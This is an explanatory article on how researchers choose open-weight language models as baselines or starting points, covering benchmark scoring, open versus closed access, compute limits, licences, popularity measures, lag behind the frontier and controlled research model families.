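# Open-weight language models as reference systems in capability and safety research

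## What a reference model is and why the weights must be available

A reference model is the model that a study of language models starts from or compares its result against. Few researchers can afford to train a large language model from scratch, so someone who wants to test a new training method or a safety measure usually downloads a model that a company or an institute has released, measures its baseline score, changes something and measures it again. A model that anyone can download and run in this way is called an open-weight model, after its weights, the billions of numbers set by training.

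*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7.6 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. It used reinforcement learning, in which a program checks each answer and training makes the correct ones more likely. The training could change only 13 numbers, 26 bytes in all, and it raised the model's score from 76% to 91%.

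The trick that makes so small an update possible is to leave every original weight matrix W frozen and add a correction to it:

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

Here U, Σ and V come from the leading singular directions of W, the P's are fixed random matrices, and training changes only the coefficients v, which many layers share.

The paper's claim rests on the 15-point difference between its scores before and after training, but the score before training is uncertain. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), from Alibaba's own team, gives 91.6% on GSM8K for the same model, about what Morris and colleagues got after training. Elsewhere in their paper, Morris and colleagues give a third starting score, 88.2%, which they took from an earlier study of base models and did not measure themselves. Depending on which baseline is right for their set-up, training the 13 parameters raised the score by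 15 points, by three, or not at all.

In a follow-up, *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) made 2,098 training runs on ten models, and many of the runs used the same kind of tiny update. On the instruct versions of Qwen2.5, they could not tell the gains from noise. But training four numbers improved the version of Qwen2.5-7B without chat training by 6.9 points on a harder set of problems. The study was not an exact replication, since it trained the 7B models on those harder problems and cut answers off at 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), while Morris and colleagues had allowed 4,096 on GSM8K. Still, the same method on the same model family looks impressive or negligible depending on which released version the researcher starts with.

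### Three roles

In the study by Morris and colleagues, the downloaded model was the starting point of an intervention. A reference model can also be the object a researcher measures, for example to test whether it assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one. It can also be a baseline for judging another model. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists Alibaba's new model at 91.6% on GSM8K, next to the chat versions of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B at 84.5% and Google's Gemma 2-9B at 76.7%, to show that the new model is good for its size.

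Each role has different requirements. An object of measurement has to stay the same between measurements. A researcher who uses a model as a starting point needs permission and the means to alter it. A yardstick is of little use unless both models are given the same questions under the same conditions. One model often plays two of these roles in the same paper, so it helps to ask which role a given sentence relies on. The term "reference policy" in reinforcement learning means something different. It is a frozen copy of the model under training, and the algorithm penalises the trained copy for drifting too far from it.

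### How a model gets its weights

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. The weights determine that computation. To write an answer, a program picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, also called greedy decoding, the program always picks the most probable token.

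Developers set the weights in stages:

- **Pretraining** on a very large body of text, where the model learns to predict the next token. The result is a base model, which continues text but has no particular habit of answering questions.
- **Mid-training**, a late stretch of pretraining on selected data, often mathematics, code and question-answer text.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** (SFT) on example answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, now on demonstrations of what a good reply looks like.
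- **Reinforcement learning**, where the model writes its own answers and training reinforces the better ones. If a program can check the answers, as it can in much of mathematics, the method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

Not every model goes through all four. An instruct model is a version with enough of the later training to follow instructions and hold a conversation.

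The last two stages, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning, are mathematically similar. Both raise the log-probability of the tokens in a reply y to a prompt x. In SFT, y is a given demonstration and every token counts equally. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the model writes y itself and the reward R(y) multiplies the whole update, so a wrong answer with reward zero does not change the weights.

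Morris et al. and Kulkarni et al. both used a refinement called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It samples several answers to the same problem and scores each one by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets a weight of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are correct or all four are wrong, the problem contributes nothing to training. The baseline therefore matters for the training as well as the write-up, because a model that almost always fails or almost always succeeds produces few groups with both correct and wrong answers.

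### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) define closed and open-weight models in a way that suits research use. A closed model takes in text through an interface, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text. Their example is ChatGPT in a browser. The developer of an open-weight model provides the complete weights, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input and read the whole probability distribution.

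A fully open model is released with its training data and training code as well as its weights. In *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) lists Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM among the fully open models, and Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek among the families that release only weights. He treats openness as a spectrum and places NVIDIA's Nemotron models in between because the company has published much but not all of their training data. Separately, some open-weight models have licences that set conditions on commercial use or forbid certain applications, and Lambert does not count such licences as open source.

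### The benchmarks and what a score means

Four sets of mathematics problems recur in this literature. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take several steps to solve. The common split, used for instance in *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that even the largest models did poorly on GSM8K. By 2024, Alibaba was reporting a score of 95.8% for its 72-billion-parameter instruct model, which leaves little room for improvement.

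MATH is a harder collection of competition problems, sorted by difficulty. MATH-500 is a 500-question subset of its test problems, which most studies now use instead of the full test. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly competition whose 30 questions form a small, much harder test. One question is worth 0.08 percentage points on GSM8K, 0.2 on MATH-500 and 3.3 on AIME.

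Because answers vary from one sample to the next, a score needs a definition. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The obvious way to measure pass@k is to draw k answers to each problem and see whether any is right, but this gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, proposed to draw a larger number n, count the c correct ones, and compute for each problem

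pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain only wrong ones. The score on the benchmark is the average over its problems.

Suppose three of ten answers are correct and k is 2. Of the 45 possible pairs, 21 contain only wrong answers, so the formula of Chen and colleagues gives a pass@2 of 1 − 21/45, or 0.533. This estimate is unbiased because every group of k answers among the n is itself a fair draw of k. Estimating pass@1 as 0.3 and computing 1 − (1 − 0.3)² instead gives 0.51. That method gives scores that are too low on average because (1 − p)^k is convex, so random error in the estimate of p raises the average value of (1 − p)^k and lowers the score.

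Pass@k scores a model as though someone with the answer key picked the best of its k attempts. Codex, the code-writing model that Chen and colleagues tested, solved 28.8% of their programming problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred. The best temperature also depends on k. For one of their smaller models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. Greedy accuracy differs from both pass@1 and pass@100 because it uses a single answer generated without sampling. Kulkarni and colleagues report it separately from the average over four sampled answers, which estimates pass@1.

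### What a closed model hides

None of these scores requires access to the weights. A researcher could send the GSM8K questions to a closed model and count the correct answers. Michaelov and colleagues argue that the count would support fewer conclusions than it appears to, and they give three reasons.

Michaelov and colleagues describe a versioning problem with closed models. A study of a model is useful to others only if the model's name later refers to the same model, and developers of closed models change their products, sometimes without announcement. They cite a test in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had to tell whether a number is prime. Scores changed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 releases. Both of those versions of GPT-3.5 have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat the test on them. Downloaded weights do not change, but Michaelov and colleagues still advise researchers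 to note the download date and keep a copy where the licence allows it, because a developer can replace or withdraw the files. Different hardware and software can also change an open-weight model's results, but researchers can at least record which hardware and software they used.

A closed model's answers come from a whole product, which may also include a hidden system prompt, filters, web search, a calculator or an undisclosed way of choosing tokens. This creates a credit assignment problem, because if one product beats another at arithmetic, the reason may be a calculator rather than a better language model.

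The information restriction problem is that a closed model returns text, but many research questions need probabilities. In one example, a camper who has forgotten her pillow fills an old sweater with something instead. A model with some grasp of the physical world should find "leaves" more probable than "water" as the next word, even if neither is its first choice. A researcher who has the weights can compare the two probabilities directly, but one who doesn't has to ask the model a question about the sentence. That is a different task, and it probably favours larger models with more chat training.

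Which problem matters depends on what the researcher wants to establish. Michaelov and colleagues summarise it roughly as follows.

| Aim | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Show that some system can do a thing at all | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Produce a candidate answer that someone can check | Sufficient | Sufficient |
| Evaluate how a model behaves | Only with stable versions | Sufficient |
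| Compare models | Only with stable versions and known components | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from outputs | Only with both of these and fuller output | Sufficient |
| Explain behaviour from the internals | Not sufficient | Sometimes; may need training data or code |

The row on evaluation is more lenient than the body of the paper, which argues that hidden components threaten evaluation as well. The two are consistent if we distinguish the product from the language model inside it. With stable versions, a researcher could evaluate the product as a whole, but not the model.

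The last row shows the limits of having only the weights. If test questions were in the training data, a high score may reflect memory, and the weights do not come with a list of what was in that data. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* describes a filter that removed training text that had long overlaps with test questions, but without the data an outsider cannot check how well it worked. Researchers studying how training data shapes behaviour may need the data itself, snapshots of the model from during training, or several training runs with different random seeds, and only fully open models offer much of this.

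Closed models are adequate for the uses in the top two rows. If a closed system solves a hard problem once, that shows such a system can exist, even if the developer later changes it. If it writes a mathematical proof, the proof can be checked without access to the model. Michaelov and colleagues also accept closed models as an upper reference point, though an unstable one, and as the right models to study when the question is how deployed products affect their users.

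They are less willing to accept higher scores as a reason to use a closed model, and say that reported performance alone is generally not enough. This seems right for a study of a training method, which needs a fixed starting point more than a strong one. It is less convincing for a study of how the most capable current systems behave, since a weaker open-weight model may be easier to study but still the wrong choice.

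### What researchers do with the weights

Michaelov and colleagues are mostly concerned with observing a model as it stands, but a model used as a starting point has to be altered. *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025) surveys how researchers do this. It was published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University. The survey covers eight open-weight families, from GPT-2 (2019) to Llama 3 (2024), chosen mainly by downloads and leaderboard appearances. For each family, Miller and colleagues searched for papers that name it in the title or abstract and took up to 100 of the most cited, which gave 557 papers. They kept the 258 that used a model in a way that needs its weights, or 242 after removing duplicates, and sorted the uses into seven kinds. One paper could include several kinds of use.

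| Use | What it involves | Share of the 258 papers | Possible with a closed model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Adapting a model to a task or subject | 67% | In limited form |
| Examination | Inspecting weights and internal activity | 27% | In limited form |
| Compression | Making a model smaller or less precise | 27% | No |
| Modification | Other changes, such as editing single layers | 16% | No |
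| Continued pretraining | Adding general knowledge from large datasets | 8% | No |
| Combination | Merging models or parts of them | 8% | No |
| Hardware benchmarking | Testing models on different machines | 1% | No |

The eighth use, prompting, means sending inputs and studying the outputs, and it works equally well on open and closed models. Miller and colleagues looked at about 200 papers that mention GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used the models; all 129 prompted them and none fine-tuned them. A separate search found eight papers that had fine-tuned a closed model, all through OpenAI's interface. That interface accepts a training file of limited size and a handful of settings, and returns little more than the training and validation loss. During the survey, OpenAI cut the file limit from 1 gigabyte to 512 megabytes, an example of the dependence that Miller and colleagues warn about.

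Miller and colleagues excluded papers that only prompt an open-weight model, so the 67% is a share of the research that needs weights, not of all research on these models. They also excluded papers that mention a model only to compare performance with it, so their figures hardly cover the use of models for performance comparison. The search favoured well-cited papers with a model's name in the title or abstract. None of the eight model families had publicly available pretraining data, so the survey could not cover research that requires a fully open model.

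## Choosing a model family

A model family is a group of models that one developer releases under a common name, usually in several sizes and with similar training. Qwen2.5, for instance, ranges from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Researchers choose a family mostly by elimination, ruling out those that don't suit the research question or won't run on the available hardware. They then choose among the rest based on tools, licences, earlier papers and closeness to the frontier.

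### What the question requires

Most research questions require only the weights. Researchers can use any open-weight model to test whether a new reinforcement-learning method raises a score, or whether users can persuade a model to ignore its safety training. Questions about pretraining usually call for a fully open model, ideally one with checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training.

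This rules out most of the well-known models. None of the sixteen notable open releases covered in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. In his list of key models for research, Lambert counts BLOOM and Tülu 3 as fully open, along with Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM. However, Tülu 3 is an open recipe for only the later stages of training. Its developers applied it to Llama 3.1, and Meta has not published Llama's pretraining data.

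### Size against available compute

*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang et al., 2025) covers 5,889 papers on large pretrained models that eight major conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, and the most common type was NVIDIA's A100. Only about 17% of papers gave a number, and the true median is probably somewhat higher, because in a survey covering 140 papers, 46% had used more GPUs than the paper indicated.

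Memory largely determines how big a model four GPUs can train. In the usual set-up, each weight takes up about 16 bytes during training: two for the weight, two for its gradient (the direction in which to change it) and twelve for a more precise copy and two running averages that the optimiser keeps. Four A100s with 80 gigabytes each hold 320 gigabytes, enough for at most 20 billion weights. The real limit is lower because the computation also needs memory. A model with seven or eight billion weights fits comfortably.

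The table applies the same arithmetic to larger models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), a survey of how widely people use open models, gives the size of DeepSeek-R1. The size of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, comes from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), and the size of Amazon's Ergo comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The Next Web reported the size of Mistral Large 4 in October 2026.

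| Model | Weights | Memory to hold them at 2 bytes each | Memory to train them all | 80 GB GPUs for training, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.6 billion | 15 GB | 122 GB | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | about 120 billion | 240 GB | 1.9 TB | 24 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1.3 TB | 10.7 TB | 135 |
| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | 2 TB | 16 TB | 200 |
| Amazon Ergo | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 TB | 17.6 TB | 220 |
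| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5.6 TB | 44.8 TB | 560 |

Most of the very large models are mixtures of experts, so each token passes through only some of the weights. DeepSeek-R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for any one token. This saves arithmetic but not memory, since the next token may need different weights.

A researcher can avoid nearly all the memory needed for gradients and averages by freezing the original weights and training a small correction, as Morris and colleagues did with 13 parameters. But the frozen weights must still be held in memory, which for Kimi K3 takes 70 GPUs at two bytes per weight. Storing the weights at lower precision reduces the memory they need by a factor of two to four.

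Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4, Ergo and DeepSeek's flagship models are too large for most laboratories to train. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, is very likely too large as well, as is GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu, whose GLM-4.5 already had 355 billion weights in 2025. Most groups can study these models only by renting time on machines where someone else has installed them. Qwen, Llama and Gemma are different because their developers also publish small models. OpenAI's gpt-oss is in between. The 20-billion-weight version is at the edge of what four GPUs can train in full, and the 120-billion-weight version is well beyond it.

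### Base versions, tools and licences

Some studies need a base model, for example to see what reinforcement learning does to a model with no chat training. Qwen, Llama and Gemma have base versions in the sizes researchers use most. OpenAI released only post-trained versions of gpt-oss, so these studies need a different family.

Existing tools can matter even more, particularly in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Much of that work uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that take the activity at one point in the model, a list of several thousand numbers, and rewrite it as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Some of the features have a recognisable meaning, such as a topic or a language. Training good autoencoders for every layer of a model takes a lot of compute, so many researchers choose a model for which someone has already published them.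 Google DeepMind released a set for Gemma 2 in 2024, called Gemma Scope, and another group released one for Llama 3.1-8B. An autoencoder is specific to the model weights it was trained on, so it is useless for another family, and researchers should check how well it still works on a fine-tuned version of the same model.

Licences rarely stop an academic study, but they can affect what the researchers may publish afterwards. Lambert sorts the main ones as follows. DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 come under the MIT licence, and Qwen, gpt-oss and Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. Both allow almost any use as long as the notice stays attached. Other developers write their own conditions:

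- Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from companies that sell access to it and earn more than $20 million.
- GLM-5.3 requires a security review from companies above $10 billion.
- Llama 4 requires "Llama" in the name of any derived model.
- The first three generations of Gemma come with a list of forbidden uses, and Google may restrict use remotely.

Lambert notes that the courts have not tested much of this. The bans on certain uses are the terms most likely to matter for safety research, where a study may deliberately train a model to misbehave and then release it. Reading the exact model's licence file is safer than relying on a summary, because summaries can disagree. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a large database of models, lists Gemma 4 under restricted use, while Lambert lists it under Apache 2.0. Developers also sometimes license sizes of the same model differently.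 Alibaba released Qwen2.5 under the Apache licence, except for the 3-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions.

### Comparability, and what researchers use

A new training method is easier to judge if earlier methods started from the same model. This favours models that other people already use. There are several ways to find out which models those are, but they measure different things.

Experimental use is the most relevant measure and the hardest to get. Hao and colleagues found that Llama was the most frequently used model in the papers they studied, followed by OpenAI's GPT models. Their ranking does not separate papers that trained a model from papers that only prompted it, and it ends with 2024, when Qwen2.5 was just becoming popular. Miller and colleagues started from mentions of model names in titles and abstracts, which are easier to count, but a paper may mention a model only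 as a comparison.

Newer counts use downloads. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Qwen overtook Llama in total downloads in September 2025 and had 942 million by March 2026, against 476 million for Llama. A download is any request for a model's files, so an automated test that fetches the same small model every night adds one each time, while a company that copies a model once and serves it to thousands of people adds only one in total. As a result, small models dominate, with those under ten billion weights accounting for about three quarters of all downloads. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as all the models from Zhipu, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot, NVIDIA and OpenAI combined.

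The totals also depend heavily on who counts them. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) put downloads of Llama 3.1 and 3.2 at more than 500 million in 2025 alone, which is more than Lambert and Brand count for all Llama models since late 2023. Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that its models had passed three billion downloads in six months. At the rate Lambert and Brand measured in February 2026, Qwen would get about 0.9 billion downloads in six months. They leave out embedding and image models and filter suspicious spikes from their older data, which may explain part of the difference. All three counts put Qwen ahead of Llama, but they differ too much to support many firmer conclusions.

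Derivatives, the modified versions that people upload, are a better guide for this purpose because making one requires changing the model. According to Lambert and Brand, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen and 82,506 of Google's models in its August 2026 report, which Constellation Research quotes. Many derivatives come from hobbyists and companies, so these figures don't measure research use either.

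Paid use gives another ranking. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31% of the traffic among leading open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to hosted models. Xiaomi had 27% and Meta had none. People seem to download small models and pay for hosted access to large ones.

Lambert's list of October 2026 is one experienced researcher's judgement rather than a count, and he helped build several of the fully open models on it. For research with weights only, he names OPT and the first three generations of Llama, then Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM and gpt-oss are on his timeline of important open-weight models but not on his research list. Gemma is on neither, which seems harsh given how much interpretability work depends on it.

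All this points to Qwen as the default for new training studies, while much of the older literature used Llama. But some training results seem to hold only for Qwen, a problem covered in a separate section below.

### How far behind the frontier

For research on what current AI systems do, it matters how closely an open-weight model resembles the best closed ones. Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind range from about two to eight months, largely because people measure the lag differently.

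Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag is the time since that date, so a statistical tie counts as catching up. The lag averages four months, or six under a stricter rule that requires the open model's estimated score to be higher.

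Raschka uses a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and counts the days since the first closed model reached the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November 2026 and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so a figure for the day of release will be lower than an average over time.

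Mozilla estimated that open-weight models lag closed models by about 4.4 months, using data from METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. That length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so they can handle tasks about 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open-weight models can.

Government institutes have run their own tests. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the result from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on hacking skills, in which open-weight models had lagged by 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* collects AISI's later results for individual skills.

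| Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Many benchmarks, average over five months | 4 months, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 177 for Ergo |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch, tests of April 2026 | CAISI's overall measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
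| UK AISI, in Import AI, July 2026 | Hacking skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking skills, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | about 7 months |

A model can be close to the frontier overall but further behind in one skill. Based on Kimi K3's release results, Lambert's newsletter Interconnects judged that the model had cut the gap to perhaps three to five months. But the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at hacking than the most recent closed models. Epoch AI says its own figure for the gap may be too low because open models tend to do worse on benchmarks with private questions and because the leading companies do not always release their best models.

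The lag between the best open-weight models and the frontier is mostly irrelevant to a researcher with four GPUs, because she cannot train those models. In Epoch AI's database, the best open-weight model of spring 2026, Kimi K2.6, scores 151.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158.2. Gemma 2 9B, a common research model, scores 119.5, which is below the March 2023 version of GPT-4 (126.0) and about six times as far from GPT-5.5 as Kimi K2.6 is. Newer small models are closer to the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best models that fit on a consumer GPU match frontier models from at most a year earlier.

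### An old standard or a new release

The main reason to choose an older, widely used model is that other people have already worked with it. Earlier papers provide scores to compare with, tools already support it, and somebody has usually found the bugs in the tokenizer or the chat template. A researcher who gets a strange result with Qwen2.5-7B can find out in an afternoon whether others got it too, whereas she may be the first to see it with a model released last month.

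Besides scoring lower, older small models were trained on far less text than current ones. Pythia's 1.4-billion-parameter version, released in 2023, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or roughly 210 per parameter. Qwen2.5-1.5B was trained on 18 trillion, or 12,000 per parameter. This difference may well affect findings about how easily further training changes a model, or how much the model forgets. Older families also lack behaviour that safety researchers now want to study, such as long written reasoning.

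A sensible rule is to choose the model according to the comparison the paper depends on. If the claim is that one training method beats another, the older standard model is usually better, because the rival method's published results are based on it. If the claim is about what current models do, the newest model that fits on the available machines is better, even if the researcher has to build some tools herself. Running both takes more work but is more convincing than arguing in the discussion section that the result should carry over.

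### Families built as research baselines

Llama 3 and Qwen3 differ in data, tokenizer, architecture, training length and post-training. If one outperforms the other on a task, the comparison cannot show which difference was responsible. Several groups have therefore trained model families whose members differ in as few ways as possible.

| Family | What stays the same | What varies | Comparison it permits |
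|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | Data and their order | Size, from 70 million to 12 billion weights | Effect of size, and of time in training |
| PolyPythias (2025) | Data and training procedure at each size | Random seed, over fifty runs | How much a result owes to chance |
| DataDecide (2025) | Training procedure | 25 datasets, several sizes and seeds | Which data are better, and whether small models predict it |
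| open-sci-ref (2025) | Tokenizer and training procedure | Eight datasets, four sizes, three lengths of training | Effect of data across scales |
| OlmPool | Data, their order, tokenizer and learning rate | Details of the architecture | Effect of architecture |
| OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 (2024, 2025) | The developer's own published training run | Whatever the researcher changes | Effect of one change at a chosen stage |

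Biderman and colleagues set the pattern with Pythia, training every size on the same text in the same order and publishing 154 checkpoints for each. Researchers can therefore check whether a model had seen a given passage by a given step, and whether a larger model learned it sooner. PolyPythias repeated the training for the smaller sizes with different random seeds to show how much runs of the same size differ by chance, which Pythia could not show. Both are now mainly useful for studying how models change during training, because the models are weak by current standards.

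Developers test candidate datasets on small models and hope that the best one is also best at full size. Magnusson and colleagues built DataDecide, a set of models of up to a billion weights trained on 25 datasets, to check how often this works. Ranking them with 150-million-weight models correctly predicted the better of two datasets at a billion weights about 80% of the time.

#### open-sci-ref

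*open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025) extends this kind of comparison to longer training. It covers models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion weights, trained on 50 billion, 300 billion or one trillion tokens, with only the three best datasets used for the longest runs. The eight datasets are C4, the Pile, SlimPajama, FineWeb-Edu, DCLM-baseline, Nemotron-CC-HQ, the English part of HPLT-2.0 and CommonCorpus, which is multilingual and unfiltered. The paper evaluates each model on eleven standard tests.

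To compare models of different sizes, the study plots the average score against the amount of computation in training, which is roughly

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. For 1.7 billion weights and a trillion tokens this comes to about 10²² operations. The model that got this much training on Nemotron-CC-HQ averaged 0.66, the same as SmolLM2-1.7B, which had used eleven times as much. Anyone with a new dataset or training recipe can add a point to the same plot and see whether it is above or below the existing ones.

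The plot also shows that steep improvement with size can come from a weak small model rather than a good recipe. EuroLLM, a European multilingual family, seems to improve very steeply from 1.7 to 9 billion weights, but its small version is unusually poor for its computation. It averages 0.52, while a reference model with less than a tenth of the computation gets 0.55.

Nemotron-CC-HQ had the highest average score, ahead of DCLM-baseline and FineWeb-Edu, and the ranking of the top datasets was stable across sizes. After a trillion tokens, the Nemotron model leads the DCLM model by about eight points on average, but roughly three quarters of this lead comes from two of the eleven tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. Both are multiple-choice tests on which the DCLM model is at or near chance. *open-sci-ref-0.01* attributes the MMLU result to the generated, instruction-like text in the Nemotron data,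 which probably taught the model how to handle multiple-choice questions. The two datasets are much closer on the other nine tests, and DCLM is ahead by eight points on one that asks for the last word of a passage. The average is therefore less informative for choosing data for a model that will get instruction training later.

#### OlmPool

Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, in *Cracks in the Foundation*, held the data fixed and varied the architecture. They trained 26 models with seven to eight billion weights on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then gave each one the same 10 billion tokens of long documents so that it could handle longer inputs. The models differ in four design choices, every one of which at least one of the Llama, Qwen and Olmo families has made:

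- rescaling the vectors that the attention mechanism compares (QK norm), together with where in each layer the model normalises its values
- letting several attention heads share the same keys and values, which saves memory
- limiting most layers to the last 4,096 tokens
- pretraining on passages of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192

On HELMET, a set of tests with long inputs, models trained on identical data scored between 29.9 and 56.4 at a length of 32,000 tokens. Most of the choices do little harm alone, but their effects compound. Limiting the layers lowered the score by about one point in a model without shared keys and values, and by nine points on average in models with them. The number of the four choices present in a model explained two thirds of the variation in scores.

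Ordinary tests before the long-document stage predicted little of the later variation. The average score on sixteen short benchmarks explained 17% of it, and training loss explained 29%. Longer training did not remove the differences. After 50 billion tokens of long documents, the worst design still performed worse than the Llama 3 design had after one billion.

When Bertsch and colleagues compared a pool of models trained on the same data, the Llama 3 design was among the best at handling long inputs. This is good evidence that a researcher who found the released Llama 3 easier to extend to long documents than Olmo 3, and credited Meta's undisclosed data, would be mostly wrong, though the guess would have been reasonable. The result covers only long inputs and says little about other skills, such as mathematics. But nobody had reason to expect beforehand that these four design choices would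 together matter so much, and two unrelated families differ in many more than four ways. Few groups will repeat the exercise for other skills because the pool took about 170,000 GPU-hours.

#### OLMo 2 and Olmo 3

These two are ordinary, competitive model families that the Allen Institute for AI publishes with their data, code and checkpoints. The models in them differ in several ways at once, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of a single variable. They are useful as starting points for modified training runs. For example, a researcher can take a checkpoint from before mid-training, replace the mathematics text with something else, continue with the published code and compare the outcome with the institute's result from the same checkpoint. With Qwen or Llama, she could only add training at the end. Olmo 3 includes reasoning models, so researchers can now also modify the training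 stages that much current research studies.

### Three studies and the family each calls for

Suppose a group has built a new filter for web text and wants to know whether the filtered text is better training data than FineWeb-Edu. Open-sci-ref suits this question well because the group can train its own models with the published procedure and compare them with models trained on eight existing datasets. By C = 6 × N × D, training a model with 1.3 billion weights on 50 billion tokens takes 3.9 × 10²⁰ operations, or about nine days on four A100s running at 40% of peak speed. Training one with 1.7 billion weights on 300 billion tokens would take more than two months on the same hardware, so it makes sense to start small and check whether the ranking of datasets holds at larger scales. The Nemotron result shows why the group should report each test separately.

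A group with a new reinforcement-learning method for mathematics has less need for a controlled suite. A Qwen2.5 or Qwen3 model with seven or eight billion parameters is the natural choice, because readers will want to compare the method with earlier ones, most of which started from Qwen. Olmo 3 7B is a good second model because it is about the same size, comes from a different developer, and has training data that the group can search for the test problems. If the method works on Qwen but fails on Olmo, the group can investigate why.

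The third group wants to know what happens inside a model when it refuses a harmful request, and whether fine-tuning changes the features involved. Gemma 2 is a good choice despite its age, because its published autoencoders save months of work and the 9-billion-parameter version is small enough to fine-tune on a few GPUs. Before interpreting any features, the group should measure how accurately the autoencoders still reproduce the fine-tuned model's activations. To study when these features first appear during pretraining, the group would instead have to train its own autoencoders on Pythia or Olmo, because Google has not released Gemma 2's pretraining checkpoints.

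## Choosing among base, instruction-tuned, reasoning and distilled versions

A researcher who has chosen Qwen2.5 with seven billion weights still has several models to choose from. Alibaba published a general base model, a mathematics base model and an instruct version of each, and DeepSeek later trained a distilled model from one of them. The scores of these five models on the 2024 AIME differ by up to 49 points. A newly trained model can beat one of them and lose to another, so the choice of version can decide whether a method seems to work.

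### The versions and their training

| Version | Example | Training | Suits a study of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Qwen2.5-7B | Pretraining, usually with mid-training | What a later training stage adds |
| Specialised base | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder | A base model plus further pretraining on one subject | Later training on a model that already knows the subject |
| Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Base model, then SFT and reinforcement learning | Behaviour towards users, or small changes to a finished model |
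| Reasoning | DeepSeek-R1 | Base model, then large-scale reinforcement learning, usually with some SFT | Long written reasoning |
| Distilled | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | SFT on a stronger model's outputs | Long written reasoning in a small model |
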